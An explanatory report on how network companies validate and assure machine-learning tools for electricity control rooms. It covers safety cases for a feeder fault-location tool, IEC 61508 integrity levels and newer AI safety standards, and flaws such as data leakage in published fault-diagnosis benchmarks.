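# Assuring machine-learning tools in electricity control rooms: validation methods, their gaps and operator trust

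## What control rooms do and where machine learning enters

Engineers in an electricity control room watch a power network day and night and keep it running by switching equipment, instructing power stations and sending out repair crews. Network companies are beginning to use machine learning in this work, meaning software whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Assurance means producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in such a system for a stated use. Assurance matters because a repair worker may touch a live conductor if a tool marks the wrong stretch of line as dead, and a bad switching recommendation on the high-voltage network can contribute to a regional blackout.

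### Keeping the network within its limits

Transmission operators run the high-voltage network that carries power over long distances, and distribution operators run the local networks that deliver it to streets and factories. Both must keep their networks within physical limits. Lines overheat and sag if they carry too much current, voltage must stay within a set range at every substation, and generators must stay in step with one another after a disturbance, which engineers call stability.

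Operators monitor the network through sensors at substations, which report power flows, voltages and the position of each circuit breaker (a switch strong enough to interrupt a fault current), usually every few seconds. Some readings are noisy, some are wrong and some never arrive. In a transmission control room, the energy management system, which collects and analyses the readings, therefore uses state estimation to find the set of voltages x across the network that best fits them. It usually minimises the sum, over all measurements i, of (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ², where zᵢ is the reading, hᵢ(x) is the value that the network equations predict for it, and σᵢ is the instrument's expected error. The software can detect and discard a reading that conflicts with all its neighbours.

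Contingency analysis builds on that estimate. A contingency is the possible loss of a line, generator or other element. For each contingency on a list, the software removes the element from its model, recalculates the flows and reports any limit the network would breach. The analysis is based on the N-1 rule, which requires the network to stay within its limits after any credible loss of a single element.

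Take two identical parallel lines between the same two substations, each rated 100 MW and each carrying 60 MW. Every meter reads normal, and each line has 40 MW to spare. But if lightning knocks out one of them, its 60 MW shifts at once to the other, which then carries 120 MW, a fifth more than its rating. So the network already breaks the N-1 rule, before anything has gone wrong. The operator has to bring the total down to 100 MW or find another path for the remaining 20 MW. (Some operators accept a short overload after a fault, since a line takes minutes to heat up, provided that they have a remedy ready.)

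In the linear approximation, the flow on line l after the loss of line k is f_l + d·f_k, where f_l and f_k are the flows before the loss and d is the fraction of line k's flow that shifts to line l. For two parallel lines d is 1, but in a meshed network it differs for every pair of lines, and operators do not work it out by eye.

Engineers call the linear calculation DC power flow, though the network runs on alternating current. The full calculation, AC power flow, also gives voltages and reactive power, which sustains voltage without delivering energy. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review of switching software by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), reports that DC results are typically within 1 to 2 per cent of the AC answer but can be off by up to about 25 per cent. The AC calculation takes about 18 times as long on a network the size of Britain's. Much of the software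 in this field uses DC for speed and then checks the answer with AC.

When a limit is at risk, the operator can pay generators to change their output, or redirect the power by switching how lines connect at substations, which is called a topology action. Switching is quick and needs no extra fuel, whereas starting a power station can take hours, but it is hard to know what to switch. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers at the French transmission operator RTE, describes how operators mostly explore remedies by hand, drawing on experience, and try each one in a simulator before they act. Learning a different part of the grid can take an operator months.

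When a tree falls on a line, protection relays detect the abnormal current and open the breakers in a fraction of a second, without human involvement. Many faults clear by themselves, and automatic reclosing restores the line. If the fault persists, control room staff work out which breakers have opened, isolate the damaged section and restore the rest, often by feeding it from a neighbouring circuit. A crew repairs the damage only after the section is dead and earthed. This work is a daily task for distribution operators in particular, whose networks mostly branch outwards, so that one fault cuts customers off.

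### Three kinds of tool

Learned software can enter at several points of this work, and the time available for a decision differs enormously between them.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What comes out | Time for a decision | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault analysis | Current and voltage recordings, relay and breaker signals | Type and position of the fault | Milliseconds to trip a line; minutes to direct a crew | The relay itself, or a control engineer and a field crew |
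| Outage management | Customer calls, smart-meter signals, weather, network map, crew positions | The device that probably opened, the customers affected, a restoration time, an order of repairs | Minutes to hours | A dispatcher and repair crews |
| Network operation | State estimate, forecasts of demand and wind, list of contingencies | A topology action or a change in generation | Seconds to minutes in live operation; hours in day-ahead planning | A control engineer, or the software itself |

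A wrong restoration time annoys customers, but a wrong fault position sends a crew to the wrong pole, and a wrong fault type may lead someone to re-energise a conductor that is lying on the ground. The danger is less visible in network operation, because a bad topology action may leave every flow normal until the next contingency, as with the two lines above.

The search is also hardest in network operation. NESO and its counterparts abroad have long corrected problems with one topology action, or rarely two, chosen beforehand. With 1,000 possible actions there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and each combination needs checking against every contingency. NESO estimates that considering two or three actions at a time could still save 1 to 3 per cent of balancing costs, or up to about £75 million a year. University studies report potential cuts of up to 50 per cent in the cost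 of relieving congestion, but these require more simultaneous actions than any control room could carry out.

### The machine-learning terms

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the operator that manages 90 per cent of the Texas load, defines the usual terms. In machine learning, an algorithm improves at prediction or decision by training on data. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs using adjustable weights and passes the result on, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment, usually a simulator, and gradually learns from rewards and penalties to act in ways that earn a high total reward.

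A language model is a neural network, trained on vast amounts of writing, that produces text by predicting what comes next. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States says such models make false statements because they continue a text by probability and do not "know" what a word means.

Machine learning is attractive for switching because it is fast. Engineers can train a neural network on thousands of solutions from a conventional solver, and it then proposes a topology without solving the equations again. NESO considers this speed the main benefit, but notes that the models need clean historical data, perform poorly when the grid changes, lose accuracy on cases unlike their training data and give little insight into how they reach their results.

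### Advice and control

An advisory tool recommends an action, and a person decides whether to take it. GridOptions, for instance, proposes topology actions to manage the next day's congestion. A closed-loop controller carries out its own actions without a person approving each one. Control rooms have relied on closed loops for decades, in protection relays and in systems that automatically adjust generators to hold frequency, but those loops follow rules written by engineers.

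Marot and colleagues argued in 2020 that machine learning should advise operators rather than replace them, because a fully autonomous grid fell short on coordination, responsibility, accountability and explanation, which still required people. They compared their assistant with the grades of automation for urban railways, which run from manual operation (grade 0) to unattended operation (grade 4), and placed it nearest to grade 2, semi-automatic. Models have improved a great deal since then, but better models don't settle who is accountable for a decision, which is the main basis of the argument.

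Nobody can approve an action that has to happen within 100 milliseconds, so a relay that uses machine learning would be a closed-loop controller even if it were labelled advisory. Advisory tools have a different weakness, because an operator may carry out only part of the advice. NESO points out that the best set of topology actions works only as a whole, so carrying out half of it may not give half the benefit, and may give none. Evidence about an advisory tool therefore has to cover both the recommendation and what the operator does with it.

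### How far operators use them

By operators' own accounts, control rooms make little use of machine learning beyond forecasting. ERCOT reported two machine-learning tools in operational use in August 2025, neither of which switches any equipment. One forecasts how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, a day ahead and a week ahead. Several models of different types run side by side and their results are averaged, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

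ERCOT also counts price-anomaly detection among its deployed uses, but the tool it describes is still in development, and hand-written rules do the detection for now. It lists fault detection and outage prediction only as possible applications, along with a language model that would recommend emergency measures such as load shedding (deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest). ERCOT warns in the same white paper that the probabilistic nature of language models limits their reliability in critical applications, so the load-shedding tool seems unlikely to be deployed soon. The obstacles ERCOT names include incomplete and scattered data and a staff with little training in machine learning.

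NESO gives the fullest account of switching software. Its project team interviewed nine transmission operators and six vendors and studied others from published material. The team counted 13 operators with partly developed solutions "in operation", a term that covered test environments and limited support for the control room. Typically, a support team runs the simulations and then advises the operators. No product handled thermal, voltage and stability limits together, automatically and at scale, and none was fully integrated with the energy management system. Only a few operators had begun working with machine learning, all at an early stage. NESO plans to have a first version for thermal limits, based on DC power flow, by March 2028 and a complete solution in April 2036.

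A survey by a working group of CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, gives a wider but older view. Between late 2022 and early 2023, the group questioned 109 participants from 26 countries, including 58 system operators. It then selected five applications for its report, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, based on their maturity and the interest in them: renewable energy forecasting, dynamic security assessment (whether the network would stay stable after a disturbance), alarm management and reporting, visual inspection of equipment, and congestion management. The survey covered uses under consideration as well as actual ones, so an application's inclusion is weak evidence that anyone uses it in live operation.

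More recent announcements mostly concern research and preparation. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time under its Genesis Mission. PNNL and Amazon Web Services plan to try AI tools for dealing with storms, wildfires and attacks, using the laboratory's own operating centre rather than a live grid. The successes that American companies report are often in planning. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants. Mistakes in planning can still be serious, but engineers have time to find them.

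Eurelectric, the European electricity industry federation, says in *Current intelligence making AI work for grids customers and climate* that the electricity system is "not fully ready yet" to deploy AI at scale. It also says that system operators lack guidance on which applications count as high-risk and on who is liable.

### Learned models, optimisers and plain statistics

Some of what vendors sell as AI contains no learned model, and the term has always been loose. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades, including expert systems, which apply specialists' written-down rules. It is therefore useful for anyone judging the evidence to ask where a tool's output comes from.

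An optimiser works from an objective and constraints written by engineers. It may run for a long time or find no answer, but any answer it returns satisfies those constraints to within a numerical tolerance, and an engineer can check it against each one. Errors come from a wrong grid model, wrong data or a missing constraint. Statistical tests are simpler still. A Z-score, one of the methods in ERCOT's price tool, measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average, and anyone can recompute it. A trained neural network offers neither a guarantee that its answer satisfies the constraints nor a calculation that is easy to check. It will produce an answer for any input, including a grid layout that never occurred in its training data, and a bad answer may look as plausible as a good one.

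The boundary between machine learning and conventional methods is not always clear. ERCOT classes linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, as machine learning. Strictly, that is correct, although its few coefficients can be inspected. Many products also combine methods, with a neural network proposing a switching action and a conventional power-flow calculation checking it, so each part needs its own kind of evidence. The distinction also affects how to interpret claims of success. NESO cites savings of $100 million from a North American tool for managing congestion, but it attributes savings on that scale to "basic" solutions. The savings are therefore good evidence for automated switching advice but provide almost no evidence about learned models.

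### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what is needed in real use. Suppose the specification for a switching tool requires that it never recommend an action after which the loss of any single line would overload another. An engineer can verify this by running a contingency analysis on each recommendation in a large test set. The tool might pass every time and still fail validation because the specification left out voltage, or because the advice takes six switching steps when the operator has time for two. It might also have passed on a network model that no longer matches the actual substation. NESO considers it paramount that the software's model match the real network, and found that most vendors were maintaining a separate copy of the network model.

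Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a standard, so a standard has to exist first. The American research institute EPRI and more than 25 founding members, including PJM and the reliability body NERC, are now trying to lay some of the groundwork. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, they will develop a risk framework, templates for documenting evidence and an open-source toolkit that utilities can use to judge whether an application is ready for operational use. A utility's own assessment with this toolkit would be assurance rather than certification. The familiar certification in North American control rooms is the one NERC gives to the operators who make the decisions.

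## Stating what must be proved, and why existing safety standards fit badly

Before anyone tests a learned tool, someone has to write down what it is for, where it will operate and which of its mistakes can hurt people. Most of this is ordinary safety engineering and needs no knowledge of neural networks. A good example to work through is a tool that locates a fault on a distribution feeder (the line from a substation to a few streets or villages) and recommends re-energising the healthy sections.

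### What the tool does, and where

In this example, a feeder has four sections in a row, A to D. A breaker at the substation supplies A, and remotely controlled switches separate the sections. A normally open tie switch at the far end of D can connect the feeder to a neighbouring feeder. An indicator at each switch between sections registers whether a fault current has passed.

A storm brings down a conductor in section C. The breaker opens, reclosing fails and the whole feeder loses power. The fault current passed the switches between A and B and between B and C, but not the one between C and D, so the first two indicators have registered it and the third has not. The tool uses this pattern and the breaker's recording of the current to identify section C as the location of the fault. It recommends opening the switches on both sides of C, closing the breaker to restore A and B, and closing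 the tie switch to restore D from the neighbouring feeder. A control engineer decides whether to follow the advice and does the switching.

This task does not need machine learning when three indicators are working. A learned model becomes useful when one is missing or contradicts the others, which is also when the model's answer is hardest to check.

The description must also include conditions of use. The tool might cover single faults on overhead feeders supplied from one end, provided that every switch reports its position and the network map is up to date. A large wind farm on section D would fall outside those conditions, because it would feed the fault from the far side and set off the third indicator. According to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, the conditions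 for a learned model must also cover how often each kind of input occurs. Training favours the common cases, so if nine in ten training faults were on underground cables, the tool could have an excellent average score and still do badly on overhead lines.

### From wrong outputs to harm

Engineers often look for possible failures in a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a workshop in which specialists go through each flow in a process and ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, excessive or late. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that the method suits flows of data as well as flows of fluid. Applied to the feeder tool, with the fault in section C, it gives something like this:

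| Output | What happens if the engineer acts on it | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | A crew patrols the line to find the fault | Longer outage |
| Names A or B | Closing the tie switch energises C from the neighbouring feeder | Electrocution or fire at the fallen conductor |
| Names D | Closing the breaker energises C from the substation | The same |
| Names C but misses a second fault in D | Closing the tie switch energises the second fault | The same, in D |
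| Names B and C together | B stays off although it is healthy | Longer outage in B |
| Names C, but from an out-of-date map | The recommended switches may not isolate C | Electrocution or fire |
| Names C, but late | The engineer may already have switched, so the advice no longer fits the network | Any of the above |

Protection relays will often open the breaker again if someone energises the fallen conductor, but they cannot be relied on to do so. The conductor may have drawn a large current when it struck its neighbour on the way down, then come to rest on dry tarmac, where it draws too little current for a relay to distinguish from ordinary load.

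A longer outage can also hurt people, such as someone on a ventilator at home, but the company already takes that risk whenever its staff find a fault by hand. The out-of-date map is a realistic entry, since NESO found that most vendors of switching software keep their own copy of the network model.

The tool has few possible outputs, so the table is probably close to complete. Adelard considers this an advantage of AI components with narrow outputs. The advantage is limited, because engineers can list the ways such a component may fail and still be unable to predict when it will.

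### Setting a tolerable rate

The dangerous rows share one chain of events, and its expected rate of injury R per year is

R = N × g × p × w × m

where N is the number of faults a year on which the tool gives advice, g is the fraction of faults that leave a conductor on the ground, p is the chance that someone is within reach of it, w is the chance that the advice would energise the faulted section, and m is the chance that neither the engineer nor any other safeguard stops the mistake.

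Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool advises on 1,000 faults a year, that 1 in 20 leaves a conductor on the ground, and that someone is within reach in 1 in 10 of those cases. Bad advice could then injure someone on five occasions a year. If the company will accept one such injury in 1,000 years, w × m must not exceed 0.001 / 5, or 1 in 5,000. A tool that is dangerously wrong 1 time in 100 meets the target only if the engineer and the other safeguards stop 49 out of 50 of its mistakes. If they stop only half, the tool may be wrong no more than 1 time in 2,500, and demonstrating that takes thousands of recorded faults.

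The multiplication depends on two assumptions. The first is that w is the error rate for faults with a conductor on the ground. These faults can give weak and confusing signals, so the tool's average accuracy probably overstates its accuracy on them. The second is that m is the engineer's chance of missing a mistake that the tool has made. If the same faulty indicator misleads both the tool and the engineer in a tenth of the tool's errors, m is at least 1 in 10, and the injury rate rises to one in 200 years even though the tool is no worse.

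Designers can lower w by letting the tool decline to answer when the evidence is poor. Adelard gives the example of a face-recognition lock that its designers bias towards refusing entry. For the feeder tool, each refusal delays restoration, and a tool that always refused would be safe but useless. The company therefore has to show both that the tool helps and that it does little harm.

### The top claim

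A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It starts from a top claim, which for the feeder tool might read:

> When a qualified control engineer uses the tool on single faults on the listed types of overhead feeder, with every switch reporting its position and an up-to-date network map, its advice will cause an injury no more than once in 1,000 years. The company has reduced this risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

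The last clause is the usual British test. It obliges a company to keep reducing a risk, even one below the tolerable limit, until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The top claim then divides into smaller claims that someone can check:

- The tool gives an answer only when the conditions of use hold.
- For faults with a conductor on the ground, its advice would energise the faulted section no more than 1 time in 100.
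- The engineer and the other safeguards stop at least 49 out of 50 of those mistakes.
- These figures still hold after every change to the model or to the network.

Only the second claim is purely about the model. The third is easy to write but hard to support, because a person can stop a mistake only if they have the time and independent evidence to notice it. Adelard warns that organisations often put a human in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

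Adelard describes three kinds of top claim for a system that contains AI. The owner can argue that a failure of the AI causes no hazard, that other parts of the system stop the failure from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. One tool may need all three. With the feeder tool, the company can tolerate a missing answer but has to catch one that names the wrong section. It might defend the remaining risk on the grounds that faster restoration protects people. That last argument needs a comparison with an engineer working unaided, who sometimes names the wrong section too.

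### IEC 61508 and its integrity levels

For conventional equipment, much of this reasoning already has a standard form. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform a safety function, such as a circuit that detects high pressure in a reactor vessel and shuts the process down. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 1998, and the current edition dates from 2010. Its users compare the risk of each hazard with the risk they can accept, and assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SIL) according to the reduction it must provide. Lundteigen gives the bands:

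| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL applies to a safety function rather than a device, so the result for the feeder depends on what the company defines as the safety function. If it is the tool's own advice, the right-hand column applies, because faults occur every day. A tool that is wrong 1 time in 100 would recommend energising a fallen conductor about once every two years, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is about six times too often even for SIL 1. If the company instead adds a separate check before each switching step and defines that as the safety function,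 the check has to catch a mistake about once every two years and may miss no more than 1 in 50. That requirement falls within SIL 1, and the learned model needs no SIL. On these figures, the separate check is the better option, provided it is independent of the tool.

A level also determines how carefully designers must work. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but a software fault is a design mistake that is present from the start and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. IEC 61508 therefore controls software mainly by setting requirements for how people develop it. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, for instance, it strongly recommends automated analysis of the error-prone parts of a programming language. Independent companies such as TÜV and Exida assess products against the standard and issue SIL certificates.

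### What a learned model breaks

Good development practice gives confidence in software because each step leaves something that another engineer can inspect. Lundteigen, writing mainly about process plants, and Adelard, writing mainly about nuclear sites, explain in much the same way why this fails for learned models.

Conventional assurance assumes a specification that gives the right behaviour for every input. Adelard argues that developers usually turn to AI when they cannot write one, since otherwise they could program the answer directly. The training data then becomes the real specification, which may differ from what the designers think they specified. The feeder tool's correct output is easier to specify than most, because every fault has a true location that a crew eventually finds. But nobody can write down the right response to every combination of missing indicators and distorted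 recordings. If the training data contains few examples of conductors on dry ground, the specification hardly covers the most dangerous case.

The next step is to trace each requirement into the design. In Lundteigen's example, the requirement to shut down a reactor on high pressure is traced to a named sensor, a numbered input card and channel, a piece of logic and a particular valve. An assessor can follow the path in either direction. The feeder tool's requirement never to energise a fallen conductor can't be traced to any identifiable part of a neural network, since at best it influenced the weights through the choice of training examples.

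Without readable logic, reviewers can only test the model from the outside. They can still examine the ordinary code that runs it, but the decisions are in the weights. Testing is weaker evidence here than for most software because, as Adelard points out, a learned model's output can change abruptly between two similar inputs. A model that answers correctly for faults at 2 km and 3 km along a line may still be wrong at 2.5 km.

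Machine-learning tools are also harder to retest after an update. When a programmer corrects a conventional program, reviewers can usually show which parts the change affects and repeat only the relevant tests. Retraining may change the model's answer to any input. If the vendor retrains the feeder tool to do better on cable faults, its answers for overhead lines may get worse, so the company has to repeat every test. The electricity network also changes while the model stays the same. If the company moves the open point between two feeders, the same pattern of indicators may refer to a different section. Engineers use the term "concept drift" for such a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

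Lundteigen recounts that in the 1980s many engineers doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems at all, because software was harder to understand than wired relays, its faults could go unnoticed for years, and it was easy to alter by accident. The industry responded with stricter programming languages, certified tools and the 1998 standard. This is some reason to expect standards to catch up with machine learning too, but the earlier solution was to make software simple enough to review, and nobody knows how to do that with a large neural network.

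### What the standard allows

Accounts of IEC 61508's position on AI differ. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" it. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, Part 3 of the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and does not recommend it at higher levels. Under the standard, a designer may still use a "not recommended" technique after recording the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. Part 3's entry on AI is also narrower than either account suggests, since it concerns AI for correcting faults in a running system, and it predates the spread of deep learning.

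Lundteigen's stronger wording still describes the practical effect fairly. Part 3 also lists properties that safety software should have, including a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. She explains why a trained model can hardly achieve them. A vendor seeking a SIL 2 certificate for a neural network would have to persuade an assessor on each of these properties.

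### What newer methods offer

ISO and IEC addressed the problem in a joint technical report, TR 5469 (2024), which sorts each use of AI by its role and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

The report calls these roles usage levels and labels them A to D. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system, level B AI that helps to develop one, level C AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D AI that cannot affect it. The feeder tool, which is followed by an engineer and a separate check, fits level C because its errors increase how often the check has to work. The tool would move to level A if the company let it give the final permission to energise a line.

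The report sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and run-time supervision, and for class III no known set of methods reduces the risk far enough. A neural network normally belongs in class II or class III, but the report has no numerical test to decide which. At level C a class II model needs "an appropriate set of requirements", which its owner has to work out case by case. The report is therefore useful for organising a discussion between a vendor and an assessor, but offers little help in settling a disagreement between them.

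Its successor, the three-part TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements as well as guidance and examples. The German standards body's entry for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, describes a document for use alongside existing functional safety standards, so it will add to IEC 61508 rather than replace it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In July 2026, Lundteigen described the conversion of TR 5469 into a formal standard as work in progress.

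Developers who need a procedure now can use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage comes with a template for part of the safety case and a list of the evidence the template requires. For the feeder tool, developers would turn the limit of 1 dangerous error in 100 into a requirement on the model in the second stage. In the third, they would check whether the data contains enough fallen conductors, on enough kinds of ground, to support that requirement.

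AMLAS restores some of the traceability that a neural network lacks by linking each hazard to requirements, data and tests instead of to lines of code. It does not include the hazard analysis, because it starts from safety requirements that engineers have already derived for the whole system. It also does not specify how much evidence is enough, so two competent teams could follow all six stages and reach different conclusions about the same tool.

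### Whether anyone can justify AI at all

In a study for ONR finished in March 2026, Adelard considers the difficulty of defining an AI component's expected behaviour, together with the limits of testing, "effectively insurmountable" with current technology in all but the simplest applications. An AI component therefore cannot at present reach the reliability of conventional software.

The reasoning follows the two kinds of evidence that the British nuclear industry demands for software, which are proof of excellent development and an independent assessment of the finished product. Good development practice for AI is still unsettled and changes quickly, and following it removes fewer faults than it does in conventional software. Independent assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside. Both kinds of evidence are therefore weaker for AI, and neither can make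 up for the other.

Adelard thinks AI may be acceptable at nuclear sites where it removes more risk than it adds, and that the owner should justify the whole system, including the people and the conventional safeguards. It recommends developing assurance methods for tools that inform, advise or exercise limited control before anyone attempts full autonomy, and suggests that early users begin with systems that have no safety role. In an earlier study, published as ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the firm found the regulator's principles sound but thought the guidance needed interpretation for AI. Five years later, despite rapid progress in AI, the firm is no more optimistic about assuring the AI component itself.

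Adelard based its 2026 conclusion on engineering argument and a review of existing work, not on trials of particular models, and was considering nuclear hazards. The conclusion applies only partly to the feeder tool. The tool picks one of four sections or gives no answer, the right section eventually becomes known after every fault, and an error rate of 1 in 100 may be enough if the safeguards behind the tool work. A language model that drafts switching instructions in free text has none of these advantages, and Adelard's pessimism seems fully justified for that kind of tool.

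### What "hard to certify" means in a control room

There is no sign that advisory software in an electricity control room has ever needed formal safety certification, though nobody seems to have surveyed the rules country by country. The lack of such a requirement would be consistent with how the standards are structured. IEC 61508 deals with systems that act to make a dangerous situation safe, and an advisory tool does not act. Lundteigen's chart of the most important sector standards includes process plants, nuclear power, cars, railways, medical devices and escalators, but not network control rooms. Utilities have generally accepted such software after their own tests, and they rely on trained operators and protection relays to contain its errors.

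When a vendor calls a learned advisory tool hard to certify, the vendor probably means that no settled standard exists to certify the tool against, or that the evidence would not satisfy an independent engineer. Usually no assessor has refused a certificate. The lack of convincing evidence remains a problem even if nobody asks for one. A closed-loop controller can be hard to certify in the literal sense, because the restrictions of IEC 61508 would apply to a neural network inside a relay with a SIL requirement.

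Some companies also want more formal assurance for advisory tools. DNV's *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust*, a position paper launched in May 2026, calls for frameworks that give regulators and operators justified confidence in AI throughout its life. DNV argues that doubts about data quality, model behaviour and governance are among the main reasons AI pilots in energy networks fail to reach routine use. OGN's *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital* reports DNV's claim that these failures waste hundreds of millions of pounds.

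DNV sells verification and certification services to the energy industry and has published its own recommended practice for AI, so it stands to gain if network companies accept the argument. The general point agrees with Adelard's and is probably right, but the sum of money deserves more caution. Pilots also stall because they save too little or because nobody budgeted for connecting them to the control system.

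In OGV Energy's *DNV launches new recommended practices for safe application of industrial AI*, DNV justifies continuous assurance by saying that its usual certificate lasts three to five years, but that each new data point could invalidate one for an AI system. That could be true of a model that keeps learning in service, but most of Adelard's analysis assumes a model that developers train once and then freeze, because Adelard considers continuous learning infeasible to assure in most cases. A frozen feeder tool always gives the same answer to the same input. The evidence for it goes out of date when the network company moves an open point, replaces the fault indicators or connects a wind farm, and the company knows when it makes each change.

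## Testing fault and outage tools on recorded data

A network company that has to show its fault tool is dangerously wrong no more than 1 time in 100 usually starts by running the tool on recordings of past faults and counting how often its answers differ from what repair crews found. Researchers who test such models often report accuracies of 99 per cent or more. Many of those figures are weak evidence about a real network because of how the researchers chose the faults and divided the data.

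### From waveform to diagnosis

Recorders at substations and along feeders measure voltage and current thousands of times a second, and a short circuit distorts both. Developers cut each recording into short, overlapping windows and train models to work out from each window whether there is a fault (detection), what type it is, such as one phase touching the ground or two phases touching each other (classification), and how far along the line it is (location).

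*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is an open benchmark for this work. Its windows last 50 ms, hold 480 samples of each measured quantity and start 5 ms apart. Some of the models tested in the paper take the raw samples. The random forest, which takes a vote among 200 decision trees, instead uses seven summary statistics of each quantity, such as its mean and peak. The method in *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (Phung, Le and Nguyen, 2026) needs much less data. It uses phasors, which reduce an alternating voltage to a magnitude and an angle, from one instant during the fault and as few as three points on a feeder.

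Long before machine learning, engineers located faults by dividing the voltage at the substation by the current. This gives the impedance of the circuit up to the fault, from which they can work out the distance. Phung and colleagues note that such methods lose accuracy when the fault current is small, either because it passes through a high resistance or because inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries, limit it. A learned model can help most in those cases, so a test should include many of them.

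Researchers usually train the model on part of the data and report its score on the rest. Accuracy is the share of right answers. When fault windows are scarce, researchers often prefer the F1 score, which is high only if the model finds most faults and most of its alarms are right. Balanced accuracy averages the share of fault windows and the share of healthy windows that the model gets right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent.

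### Easy faults

Real faults are rare at any one place and few meters capture them, so researchers mostly simulate them. A simulator supplies thousands of faults with exact labels, but it leaves out much of the variation from real equipment, instruments and communication links. It also lets the researcher choose the mix of faults.

The most important choice is the resistance of the fault. When one phase touches the ground, the fault current is

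I = 3V / (Z₀ + Z₁ + Z₂ + 3R)

where V is the voltage before the fault, the Z terms are impedances of the network as seen from the fault, and R is the resistance of the fault itself. Once R is much larger than the impedances, the current falls roughly as 1/R, and so does the dip in voltage that a meter elsewhere on the feeder can register. When the dip is no bigger than the meter's own error, no model can do much with it.

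Phung and colleagues measured this effect with about 9,000 simulated faults on each of three standard test feeders. On the smallest feeder, with three meters accurate to 1 per cent, their model identified the type correctly for 98 to 100 per cent of faults below 1 ohm, 85 per cent between 10 and 32 ohms, and 66 per cent between 32 and 100 ohms. Guessing among the three types would give 33 per cent. With perfect meters, the same approach was correct for at least 99.7 per cent of faults in every resistance range. A better model would therefore help little, whereas the best available meters raised overall accuracy from 91 to about 98 per cent.

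That overall score depends on the mix of fault resistances in the test. Phung and colleagues drew resistances evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts a fifth of the faults above 10 ohms. If half of a company's faults were in that range, the same model with the 1 per cent meters would get about 85 per cent right instead of 91. Some ground faults have resistances of several thousand ohms, far outside the tested range, and a conductor lying on dry tarmac may well cause such a fault.

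Many published tests are easier still. Of the seven recent studies that Phung and colleagues compare with their own, four trained only on fault resistances of 10 ohms or less. When Phung and colleagues recreated the conditions of one of the four, with no measurement error, the model scored 99.9 to 100 per cent whether the meters were placed carefully or at random, so the test was no use for choosing between designs.

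### One fault in both training and test data

Data leakage means that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. It happens easily with waveforms, because one fault yields many almost identical windows.

In *Generalization of Graph Neural Network Models for Distribution Grid Fault Detection*, Karabulut, Manna and Develder (2025) simulated faults on a standard 123-node feeder and obtained 76,875 windows of meter data. By their count of data streams, these windows come from only 75 faults (25 places at three levels of demand), each recorded by 25 meters and cut into 41 windows. They divided the windows at random. The test set has 11,250 windows, which is not a multiple of 41, so windows from the same fault must have ended up on both sides of the split.

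The windows are 20 ms long and start 1 ms apart, so each shares 19 of its 20 samples with the next. About 68 per cent of the windows went into the training set. If each window was drawn independently, about 90 per cent of test windows (1 − 0.32²) would have at least one adjacent window in the training set. A model could therefore score well on that test largely by memorising its training data.

The study aimed to compare how well different models cope with change, and the comparison is more useful than the absolute scores. When the researchers removed some of the meters, F1 fell by about 12 per cent for the best model, which uses the layout of the network, and by up to 60 per cent for models that ignore the layout. All the tests used the same feeder.

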